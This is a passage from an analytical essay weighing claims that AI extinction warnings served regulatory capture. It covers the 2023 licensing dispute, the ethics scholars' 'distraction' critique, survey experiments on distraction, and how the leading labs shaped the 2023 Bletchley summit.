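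Other critics thought the policy would help incumbents whatever its supporters intended. LeCun took this view of Hinton and Bengio, telling Hinton that the two were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. Garry Tan, head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, made almost the same argument in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, an opinion column in TheWrap, saying that people who push for heavy regulation out of fear could be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms".

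Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an open letter on 31 October, which LeCun and Ng signed. The letter conceded that people can misuse open models, but warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. It didn't accuse anyone of lying about the risks.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, submitted a written statement, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, to a Senate forum on 6 December. Casado (2023) predicted that licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" at the expense of start-ups. He didn't name any lab or claim that the people warning about AI had planned this outcome, but he did say that they offered little or no data.

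He told senators that the industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their answers, and that this ensured the integrity of open models. But researchers hadn't solved it in 2023. The mistake doesn't affect his point about compliance costs, but it weakens his argument that openness makes safety regulation unnecessary.

Claiming only that licensing would have this effect takes less evidence than alleging bad faith, because the critic doesn't need to know what Altman privately believed. The claim is an objection to a policy, not an accusation of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, which requires intent. Altman had conceded part of the objection when he told Welch that regulation could burden small companies too heavily.

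### How the accused replied

Hinton answered Ng on 31 October. He described Ng as claiming that the idea of AI causing extinction was "a big-tech conspiracy" and pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure is good evidence that the fear didn't come only from companies protecting their profits, but it doesn't rebut Ng's actual claim that some large companies were spreading the fear. Hinton also defended the restrictions themselves, asking sarcastically whether people should open-source nuclear weapons too.

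Bengio was a university professor who had already supported a measure that would have hurt the leading lab. In March he had signed an open letter asking labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. OpenAI had the most to lose from such a pause, since it had built GPT-4 and its competitors could have used the time to catch up. Altman told the senators that the letter took the wrong approach and that tests and audits mattered more than a fixed delay. He also asked for licences. This contrast is stronger evidence that the charge was wrong about Bengio than that it was right about Altman, who also said that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months.

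Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind wasn't seeking regulatory capture, DailyAI reported. He said that governments should deal with misinformation and bias now, but should also start discussing far more capable systems before they arrived. His denial proves little, since he was one of the accused. There is slightly better evidence for Altman's sincerity, because Marcus, who sat next to him at the Senate subcommittee hearing, testified that his fear looked sincere.

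### Did Big Tech spread the fear?

Ng directed his charge at "large tech companies", but most of their leaders were playing down the dangers of AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea overhyped in 2018 and said in 2023 that AI was more likely to save humanity than destroy it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI models, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

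Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation in 2023 but avoided a question about extinction. The position of Google's Sundar Pichai was less clear, because he told an interviewer that humanity might eventually lose control of the technology. By late 2024, Elon Musk was the only sitting head of a very large technology company to have said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Bill Gates signed the extinction statement but no longer had a formal role at Microsoft. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed it.

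If talk of extinction reliably won companies protection from competitors, we would expect more of these executives to have used it. Their statements are strong evidence against the idea that the largest companies jointly invented the fear. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's version, which concerned three labs whose leaders had all signed. Google owned DeepMind and had invested in Anthropic. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, so Nadella could reassure the public while Microsoft still stood to gain from any protection OpenAI won.

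Ng's November letter raises another problem for the accusation. After talking to senior American officials, he reported that few of them thought extinction was a realistic risk and that they tended to roll their eyes at the subject. They worried more about disinformation, and one faction wanted to keep open models away from foreign adversaries. If Ng was right, fear of extinction can't have been the main reason for American interest in restricting open models, though he thought that fear had more influence in the EU.

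### What the critics stood to lose

The critics had financial interests too. LeCun's employer had released Llama 2, then among the best open-weight models, in July 2023, and strict licensing could have stopped it from releasing more powerful successors. Ng ran AI Fund, which builds and finances start-ups. Mozilla had committed $30 million to an open-source AI company in March. Gurley and Tan worked for firms that invest in start-ups.

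Casado's statement to the Senate didn't mention Andreessen Horowitz, though his job there was publicly known. Within a week Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, announced an investment round that the firm had led. Andreessen Horowitz had also reportedly bought shares in OpenAI that spring, so it had invested in companies on both sides of the argument.

Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI. The company still had a commercial interest in weaker competition, just as his critics clearly had an interest in weaker regulation.

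### What became of licensing

In September 2023 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the May hearing, published a legislative framework that included licences for advanced models. Congress didn't enact it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but didn't require them to get permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

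LeCun complained on 1 November about "arbitrary limits on computation levels". The order set no limit, and its reporting threshold was far above the computation used to train the open models of the time. Training Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Meta's largest model of July 2024, also open, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which was much closer to the threshold.

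The United States never adopted the barrier that the critics of 2023 feared most. Their campaign may have helped prevent it, but Congress rarely passes major technology laws anyway. By May 2025, Altman had changed his position and warned senators against letting regulation slow American AI (Fortune, 2025).

The critics' positions changed less. Ng supported a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and Andreessen's firm now helps fund the political campaign against such laws. In November 2025, after an Anthropic report on AI-assisted hacking alarmed a senator, LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. LeCun was then about to leave Meta to start his own company.

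## Do warnings of extinction serve Big Tech by hiding present harms?

LeCun and Ng feared that the labs' warnings would produce too much regulation, while AI ethics scholars feared too little, or rules about the wrong things. In the scholars' view, a company that talks about extinction makes its product sound powerful, draws attention away from the people the product already harms, and presents its own engineers as the only ones competent to handle the danger. Lawmakers then worry about future machines and leave today's products mostly alone, which would be weakening capture.

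### How talk of doom might help a company

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published the open letter asking labs to pause for six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of ever larger language models. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the paper objected. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

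DAIR (2023) replied on 31 March, complaining that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. It listed worker exploitation and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The reply called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". It also argued that people who imagine a mind inside a chatbot will hold the chatbot responsible for what it does, rather than the company that built it. DAIR wanted laws to force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to make them accountable for what their systems produce.

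The pause letter doesn't fit well with the theory that extinction warnings serve Big Tech, because it asked the leading companies to stop. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, made a narrower claim in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter's story about AI "benefits the supporters of FLI". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. Elon Musk was starting a competitor to OpenAI at the time, so he may well have gained from a pause, though Google and Microsoft wouldn't have.

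Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute before she ran Signal, complained in June 2023 that an "adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. The institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, told ABC News that much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis", according to AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). She compared AI systems to applied statistics and said they had no capacity for deeper understanding. That comparison is less reassuring in 2026, because AI systems can now carry out long programming tasks with little supervision and could do damage without understanding anything deeply.

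The idea that critics can advertise a product by accident predates ChatGPT. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and presents them as dangers. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Facebook can control minds is repeating the sales pitch. Vinsel was describing a mistake that critics can make without any planning by the company.

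Bender, a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend this argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They see promises of an AI paradise and predictions of an AI apocalypse as both hype, since both assume that immensely powerful AI is coming. They also argue that society could get many of the promised benefits by existing means, a point Leach takes up in her study of the Senate hearings.

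In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) when few people have asked whether anyone should. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which are overlapping movements interested in enhancing humans, colonising space or safeguarding the far future. Gebru and Torres attribute the pursuit of AGI to these movements, which they trace to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and say that AGI developers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

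In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label tells us anything and calls the beliefs it groups together loosely connected. The engineering objection doesn't depend on the history, and the history can't show that the warnings are false, because people can reach a correct conclusion from a tradition with ugly roots. The theory also fits poorly with the charge of cynical marketing, because if an ideology leads developers to expect either utopia or extinction, they probably mean what they say.

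### Does fear sell AI?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument as a series of premises and rejects most of them. Risto Uuk works for FLI, so he has a stake in the answer.

One premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think this is better explained by ChatGPT, which investors could try for themselves. There is no good evidence that the warnings added to the total, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

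Another premise is that the warnings let technology executives dominate the policy debate. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives have dominated policy in many industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. They seem right about the general pattern, but policymakers could still listen more to a lab's chief executive who has a reputation for taking danger seriously.

Executives at some AI companies have also used the distraction argument. In June 2023, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, called debates about extinction a distraction. That November, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. Both companies released models that rules on catastrophic risk might have restricted. The ethics scholars also had interests, though smaller ones. They compete with safety researchers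 for grants and attention, and Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a more specific argument, about technical work rather than rhetoric. Both list an affiliation with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, so their criticism comes from within the safety field. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who observed in 2003 that companies can use software to avoid a law and lobbying to change it. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies now use technology to do both.

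Their example of changing the law is testing models for dangerous abilities. The labs have published policies built on "if-then" commitments to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. The companies present these tests as rigorous. Anthropic says its tests provide "strong evidence" about a model's skills, and OpenAI promises "science-backed" tests.

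When governments consider binding rules, the same companies stress that the science is immature. In 2023 OpenAI told American officials that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that government should help them mature. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

More research then follows, much of it with the companies' help. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for a fund that gives grants to independent researchers, and government institutes test the companies' models. Britain's AI Safety Institute often keeps its results private, and doesn't disclose whether a company acted on them. Yew and Judge say that this makes the voluntary policies look more scientific, and so makes a law seem less necessary. They compare it to backburning, in which firefighters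 light a small fire to stop a large one, and to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a test can provide useful evidence about one model and still be too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge show that the labs made this argument, but not that it changed a law, and they don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies' motives are bad. SB 1047 is a mixed case because Amodei later told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

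Another difficulty with using this example to support the distraction theory is that SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risk, so an argument for delaying it would have weakened the rules that extinction warnings are supposed to promote. Some of the other examples fit the theory better. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that privacy-protecting methods, which keep a developer from seeing the underlying data, would make it hard to comply with the draft AI Act's requirements for datasets. Lawmakers had written those requirements partly to prevent discrimination. But Google based its argument on privacy, not on fear of extinction.

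Yew and Judge also apply their test to open models. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the Act, and the final law partly did. In California, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Companies can therefore use openness against regulation as readily as they can use safety research.

### What the survey experiments found

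The claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms is easier to test than most claims about capture. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

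Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

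The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A distraction effect would appear as a fall in their ratings of present harms:

| Rating of AI's present harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
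| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p* value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and when that many are tested, some will look true by luck.

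Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. The paper's title is a little stronger than this evidence, though the text is more careful and reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Even so, people in every group of the third study thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction dominated the public's thinking about AI.

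The participants read the headlines once and answered immediately, so the experiments can't show the effects of years of coverage. Because the control group read nothing, some of the increases may come from reading any bad news about AI.

### Why officials are different

Someone who reads about extinction can become more worried about discrimination as well, but a legislature's time is limited, and a committee that spends an afternoon's hearing on runaway AI can't spend it on hiring software. Officials also hear from lobbyists and advisers for months, rather than just reading five headlines. Budgets, expert appointments and hearings could all move towards catastrophic risk even if public opinion stayed the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open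 what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Nobody can observe what governments would have done about present harms if extinction had never been mentioned, so the evidence consists of rough counts. Leach's six Senate hearings offer one such count, and extinction did not dominate their agenda. The subcommittee devoted one hearing to journalism and another to election deepfakes, which are both present problems, and gave three of the other four general titles about rules, principles and legislation.

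The laws and orders of the period also show little sign that lawmakers were distracted from present harms. President Biden's order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses alongside its reporting rule for large models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". In 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, partly because it did not cover smaller, specialised models that might do as much harm. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act already included rules for uses such as hiring, and lawmakers kept those rules after the warnings of 2023.

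Philanthropic funding didn't disappear either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which almost quadrupled the annual amount. Its annual support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. These are only two recipients, and foundations plan grants months ahead, so the figures rule out little more than a sudden collapse in funding. They also can't show whether ethics groups would have received more without competition from safety groups.

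The critics have better evidence when it comes to who advises governments. Civil society groups complained that the British government shut them out of its 2023 summit in favour of companies. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* presents these agreements as proof that government had agreed to regulate "in lockstep with" industry expertise. But an agreement to test models isn't a regulation, and a government that wants to examine an unreleased model needs either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

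AI Now also points out that much of the industry then fought even a bill as narrow as SB 1047 "with all their might". This fits its view that the industry resists any binding rule, but it fits less well with the idea that warnings of extinction are a distraction. Companies that wanted lawmakers to focus on distant dangers should have been content with a bill about them.

### Would the same rules help with both?

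Safety advocates often reply that the same measures would reduce both kinds of harm, so nobody has to choose between them. Independent auditors could check a model for bias as well as for help with weapons, and a system for reporting incidents could collect both. In 2023, the Stochastic Parrots authors agreed with the pause letter's proposal to label synthetic media, which they had earlier made themselves. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other catastrophes more likely, which would give people worried about extinction a reason to care about present harms.

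Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that if work on present harms also reduces extreme risks, governments can do that work without making extinction a priority. This argument is persuasive for surveillance and fake videos, but less so for a danger with no present-day version. A regulator could remove all the bias from a model without learning whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. A Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In reply, *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

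The ethics scholars also answer that the measures overlap less than their supporters suggest. An audit covers only what the auditor was asked to examine. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines around catastrophic risk, loss of control and physical injury, so a company wouldn't have to report that its model had rejected tenants because of their race. An audit for dangerous abilities also wouldn't help the workers who label training data or the artists whose work went into it. Swoboda and colleagues concede part of this, noting that removing bias from a dataset might not help prevent a catastrophe.

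AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) falls between the two camps. The organisation, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects when AGI and superintelligence receive "outsized attention" while existing models already need urgent governance. Someone with this view could support SB 53 and still ask why the same legislature hadn't required an audit of hiring software.

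## Did the leading labs set the agenda of the 2023 Bletchley summit?

Critics who think warnings of extinction distract governments from present harms often point to Britain. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May, and his government then focused the summit on the kind of model those three companies make.

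### From Downing Street to Bletchley

Sunak met the executives on 24 May. According to the joint statement published afterwards, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", as well as voluntary measures the labs were considering. The executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government unit with £100 million to spend.

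In TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people who knew about the meeting recalled that Sunak raised the dangers himself, surprising his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also persuaded them to let British officials test new models before release. But the declaration the sources seem to mean, from the Center for AI Safety, came out six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the sources may have confused two conversations. Their account counts against the idea that the executives came to lobby him about extinction that day, but they may still have influenced him, since he was reacting to their warnings.

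Sunak announced the summit in June, on his first trip to the White House as prime minister. On 12 June he told London Tech Week that the three labs had promised "early or priority access" to their models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce that month. On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety practices and advises governments. In early September the government said the summit would focus on "frontier AI" and renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

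Most of the summit was private. The guests included government delegations, company heads such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, academics and a few civil society groups. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the EU discussed testing with ten companies (counting DeepMind separately from Google). These included the three labs from the May meeting, as well as Meta and Mistral, which release open-weight models.

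The participants agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They set no deadlines or penalties, and no developer had to wait for a test result before releasing a model. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) noted that Sunak didn't explain how the agreement differed from the promise he had announced in June.

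### Where "frontier" came from

In the May statement, "frontier" appeared only in a stock phrase about AI as "the next technological frontier". Researchers had long used the word loosely for the leading edge of their field. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July paper that lab employees helped to write, probably did the most to turn the word into a category for regulation, though earlier uses of it in that sense may well exist. The White House used the word on 21 July, in voluntary commitments that covered models more powerful than the current industry frontier. The Frontier Model Forum launched five days later.

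The Forum defined frontier models as large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term for general-purpose models that "could perform a wide variety of tasks" and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definitions are so similar that British officials probably worked from the Forum's, or took theirs from the same source. They also broadened it to include models that only "match" those already on sale, as well as some narrow AI systems.

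There were personal links too. Jade Leung, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, worked at OpenAI when the paper appeared and later became chief technology officer of the government's testing institute. Another co-author, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, attended the summit.

The choice of the word "frontier" is the best evidence that the labs and their associates shaped the summit. It put the labs' newest products at the centre of the discussion and left hiring software and police facial recognition at the edge. But it would be an odd way to keep out competitors, because it directs scrutiny at the labs themselves and leaves small rivals alone.

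### What the critics alleged

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, among the signatories. Cantwell-Corn's group, Connected by Data, coordinated the letter with Britain's Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories objected that the government had invited the companies that build frontier systems and "now seek to shape the rules", while marginalising workers and communities. They wanted more attention to people sacked by algorithms, refused loans because of their postcode, or subjected to biometric surveillance.

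The complaint about access was fair. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the nonprofit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society groups at a global summit were American or British, and told Perrigo that the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". But the guest list can't show what the companies gained from being there.

Other critics looked at the government's advisers. In September Politico ran an article under the headline "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". It connected them with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much of the research on AI catastrophe. A campaign group then published its own investigation, The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), which covers four people:

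- Paul Christiano had run a safety team at OpenAI until 2021, and his nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, was working with the taskforce.
- Matt Clifford, Sunak's joint representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.
- Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal had received $10 million from Google since 2016.
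- David Krueger had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism.

A government that relies on a few people who know one another may well hear too few opinions. But The Citizens didn't identify a decision that any of the four had changed, and it ended each finding with questions. It also treated money from effective altruists much like money from Big Tech, although some of the researchers whom effective altruists fund want to stop the labs. The taskforce's advisory board included Bengio, who had signed the letter asking for a pause in training. It also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser, who had their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

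Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". She expected regulation to further entrench the industry's interests. The summit produced no regulation, so her evidence was about who set the terms of debate.

### The Lords committee's warning

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses for *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), which concluded that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". Companies might lobby for favourable rules, and officials who lacked technical knowledge might come to depend on a few private experts and share their blind spots.

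Some witnesses who warned about capture had interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz repeated its co-founder's warning about a cartel. Neil Lawrence spoke of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", even though DeepMind endowed the Cambridge professorship he holds.

The committee examined Hogarth's position closely because he had invested in AI companies before he took charge of the taskforce. The government said he had agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The committee wanted more public information about such arrangements, but said there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and later changes in policy. People overstate the committee's warning when they cite it as a finding that capture had happened.

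The committee also thought the government had moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", and called concerns about existential risk exaggerated. But it said relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve", so it recommended mandatory tests for high-risk, high-impact models. These would have bound the labs more tightly than anything they accepted at Bletchley.

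### How the government answered

Ministers said before the summit that they would focus on misuse and loss of control because other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak argued that the government needed its own testers because companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework". After the summit, the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the discussion as "broad and inclusive".

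The government had less to say about capture. When the committee asked Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, what his department was doing to prevent it, he offered no new safeguards and spoke about removing barriers to innovation for smaller companies. The committee's own proposals included measuring how each new policy affected competition and having outsiders challenge officials' assumptions. After the government published its formal response in May 2024, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, complained of a lack of action to guard against capture in key public bodies, Computer Weekly reported.

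### What the companies asked for and what governments signed

There is no full public record of what the labs asked the British government for. The best substitute is what they publicly requested elsewhere, and the open letter sets out what many of their critics wanted.

| Public request | Who made it | Result at Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most capable models | OpenAI | No licences |
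| Safety tests before release | OpenAI | Non-binding plans for testing with governments |
| Independent audits | OpenAI | No audit requirement; governments recognised a growing role in external evaluation |
| Extinction risk as a global priority | Heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | A reference to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but not to extinction |
| Action on unfair profiling and surveillance | Signatories of the open letter | Bias, privacy and fairness named among issues that are "critically important", but not in the agenda for joint work |
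| An equal seat for affected communities | Signatories of the open letter | A general commitment to work with civil society |

The labs did much better on subject matter than on rules. The 28 countries and the EU that agreed the Declaration promised further work on frontier risks, but they created no barrier to new companies. They also endorsed "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, wording consistent with the views of those who opposed licensing. The Declaration didn't mention open-weight models, and Whittlestone told Perrigo that the summit hadn't left enough room to find agreement on them.

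The passages on bias and privacy suggest that the labs' critics had some influence too. Kak said the scope appeared to have widened late in the preparations to include nearer-term risks, which she welcomed. One of the first day's sessions covered elections, bias, crime and inequality. In a speech in London that week, US vice president Kamala Harris urged governments to address the full spectrum of AI risk. GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* mentions the earlier worry that effective altruists had too much influence, but concludes that the programme allowed plenty of discussion.

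### Explanations that don't require the labs

Sunak had political reasons to hold a summit on AI safety. The EU was already writing a comprehensive AI law and most of the leading companies were American, so safety testing gave Britain something distinctive to lead. The New Statesman reported that he wanted to attract AI companies' European headquarters with light regulation and public investment, and wanted the summit to make Britain a leader on AI regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently set up their European headquarters in the UK, according to The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill credited him with attempting global leadership despite criticism of the narrow guest list.

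That ambition is enough to explain the summit even if no lab lobbied for it, but it also gave the labs leverage, because a government that wants companies to open offices has a reason not to upset them. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told guests at DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's benefits.

In negotiations over testing, British officials first asked for the models' weights, the trained parameters that would have allowed deeper inspection. The labs refused, partly because they feared that other governments would demand the same. TIME reported that officials decided they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and thought keeping the labs friendly was more important than getting the weights. The labs did agree not to keep logs of the government's tests. This company influence is better documented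 than any influence on the summit's agenda, and it weakened oversight. But security was also a legitimate reason to refuse, and officials privately conceded that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

The government set out its policy of light regulation in a March 2023 white paper, two months before the Downing Street meeting, so the policy wasn't a concession to the labs' warnings.

Scientists outside the companies, including Geoffrey Hinton, had been warning governments about the same risks. Bengio agreed at Bletchley to chair an international scientific report on frontier AI. Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, had published an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023 arguing that the labs should slow their race towards "God-like AI", so the labs would probably not have chosen him for the role.

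This evidence makes it likely that the labs helped define the summit's subject but did not decide it alone. The accusation that they used Bletchley to exclude competitors fails because the summit imposed nothing on competitors.

### The documents that would settle it

Minutes of the 24 May meeting would show who raised the risk of extinction and what the executives requested. Sunak's briefing papers would be more useful, because if officials had already proposed a safety summit in them, the labs' influence that day would matter much less. Emails between officials and the companies from July to September could show who suggested the summit's "frontier" scope. Early drafts of the Declaration could show whether officials copied the Forum's definition and who asked for the lines about bias.

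None of these records appears to be public. The government has published the joint statement, the guest list, the programme and the summit's conclusions. British departments also disclose ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but usually describe the purpose in only a few words. Parliament has published the Lords committee's correspondence about Hogarth's conflicts of interest, but it concerns his investments, not the choice of agenda. Anyone can request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, though officials can refuse if disclosure would harm policymaking, commercial interests or foreign relations.

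### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The focus on frontier risks lasted for one more summit. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below an acceptable level. The hosts gave innovation and inclusion as much prominence as safety.

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment, jobs and public-interest uses of AI. JD Vance, the US vice president, warned there against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. India's AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on economic development and wider access to AI.

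If the labs captured the summits to spread fear, they quickly lost control of them. The industry's preferences may have mattered more at the later meetings, where governments talked about growth. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) studied press articles from around the summits and the AI Act talks, and found that the most common patterns of capture included claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. That fits capture that weakens regulation much better than a campaign for strict rules.

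Britain still has no law requiring the labs to submit to tests. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models, but the government's September 2026 update on AI listed no frontier AI bill.

The taskforce grew into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time, they announced that the government would explore using Anthropic's models in public services. A government that hopes to run services on a company's models has a reason to go easy on that company, regardless of what its executives say about extinction.

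## Do the labs lobby for what they say in public?

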